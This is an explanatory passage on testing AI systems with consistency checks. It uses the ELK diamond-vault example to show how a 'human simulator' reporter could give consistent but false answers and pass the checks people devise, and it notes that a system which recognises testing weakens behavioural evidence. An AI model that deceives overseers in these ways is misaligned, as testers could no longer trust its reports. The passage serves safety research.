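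Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?", using simple cases in which people can work out the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* distinguishes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator takes its answers from the AI system's own model of events. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Both answer the simple cases correctly, so they do equally well in training.

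The translator and the simulator give different answers if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If a tester also asks whether anyone has stolen the diamond and whether someone opening the vault would find it, the simulator answers no to the first question and yes to the second. Its three answers are consistent with each other, but all of them are wrong.

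One reply is that a large and varied set of checks would favour honesty. People's beliefs about complicated events often conflict, so a tester who compared thousands of plans would find strange patterns in a simulator's answers. For example, the diamond might seem to survive every robbery in which a particular program had run on the camera. The simulator would need extra machinery to explain each pattern away, while a translator would not, because all its answers come from one accurate model of events. If training favours simple solutions, it might produce the translator.

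The weakness of this reply is that a reporter has to pass only the checks that people can devise. It could do so with a model of the world that is better than a person's but worse than the AI system's. Such a reporter would recognise familiar ways of hacking a camera and correct the contradictions they caused, but miss a hack it couldn't understand. The unfamiliar hack might leave contradictions of its own, but these would help only if testers noticed them and the translator was simpler than another small improvement to the simulator. Neither is certain, particularly if the AI system's model of events is very complicated.

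There may also be a simple way to produce consistent answers. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers a reporter that uses the AI system's internal state as a random number to choose one possible world that fits the footage. ARC raised this against a proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, but it is also a problem for consistency checks. If the reporter based all its answers about a plan on the same imagined world, the answers would never contradict each other, just like the probabilities of the forecaster who imagined one detailed future. ARC points out that if simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

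This remains a thought experiment. The probes that predicted Alice's opinion are the closest evidence, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that those probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

### Keeping a test useful

Developers can reserve some relations for testing and never train on them. This can expose a model that has learned to satisfy particular checks. For example, enforcing the negation check in ArbitrageForecaster doubled its violations of the conditional check. Testing the model on new problems with a relation it has trained on is weaker, because a habit such as ignoring changes in wording will carry over to those problems.

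Some held-out relations should require the answer to change. The model that answers 0 to everything would pass any new test that requires equal answers, such as a paraphrase or reordering test. It would fail the doubling test from the 66666 problem, where the number of binary digits must go up by one.

Held-out relations are much less useful against a coherent but mistaken view. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a feature representing another person's beliefs would also satisfy any new consistency properties researchers added. The human simulator's answers can likewise satisfy relations that nobody had thought of during training.

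Newly generated checks correct for lucky selection. If the developer with 20 equally good prompts retested the winning prompt on 100 new problems, the prompt's expected violation rate would be 20% again. New checks also prevent a model from passing by memorising the old ones. They don't fix a bad relation or a generator that keeps producing the same kind of easy problem.

A developer who uses a test score to choose a prompt, pick a version of the model or decide when to stop training has optimised for that score, even if it was never part of the reward. One solution is to have a separate team run the reserved checks once, on the finished system. But if the system can recognise when someone is testing it, any evidence from its behaviour is weaker, however carefully the testers protect their checks.

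None of these precautions removes a stable bias, so testers still need solved problems to measure how often wrong answers pass. They need to repeat the measurement after each round of training, because training can change the rate. A few known answers can reveal a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found a good point to stop training by using the answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170 of 17,398.
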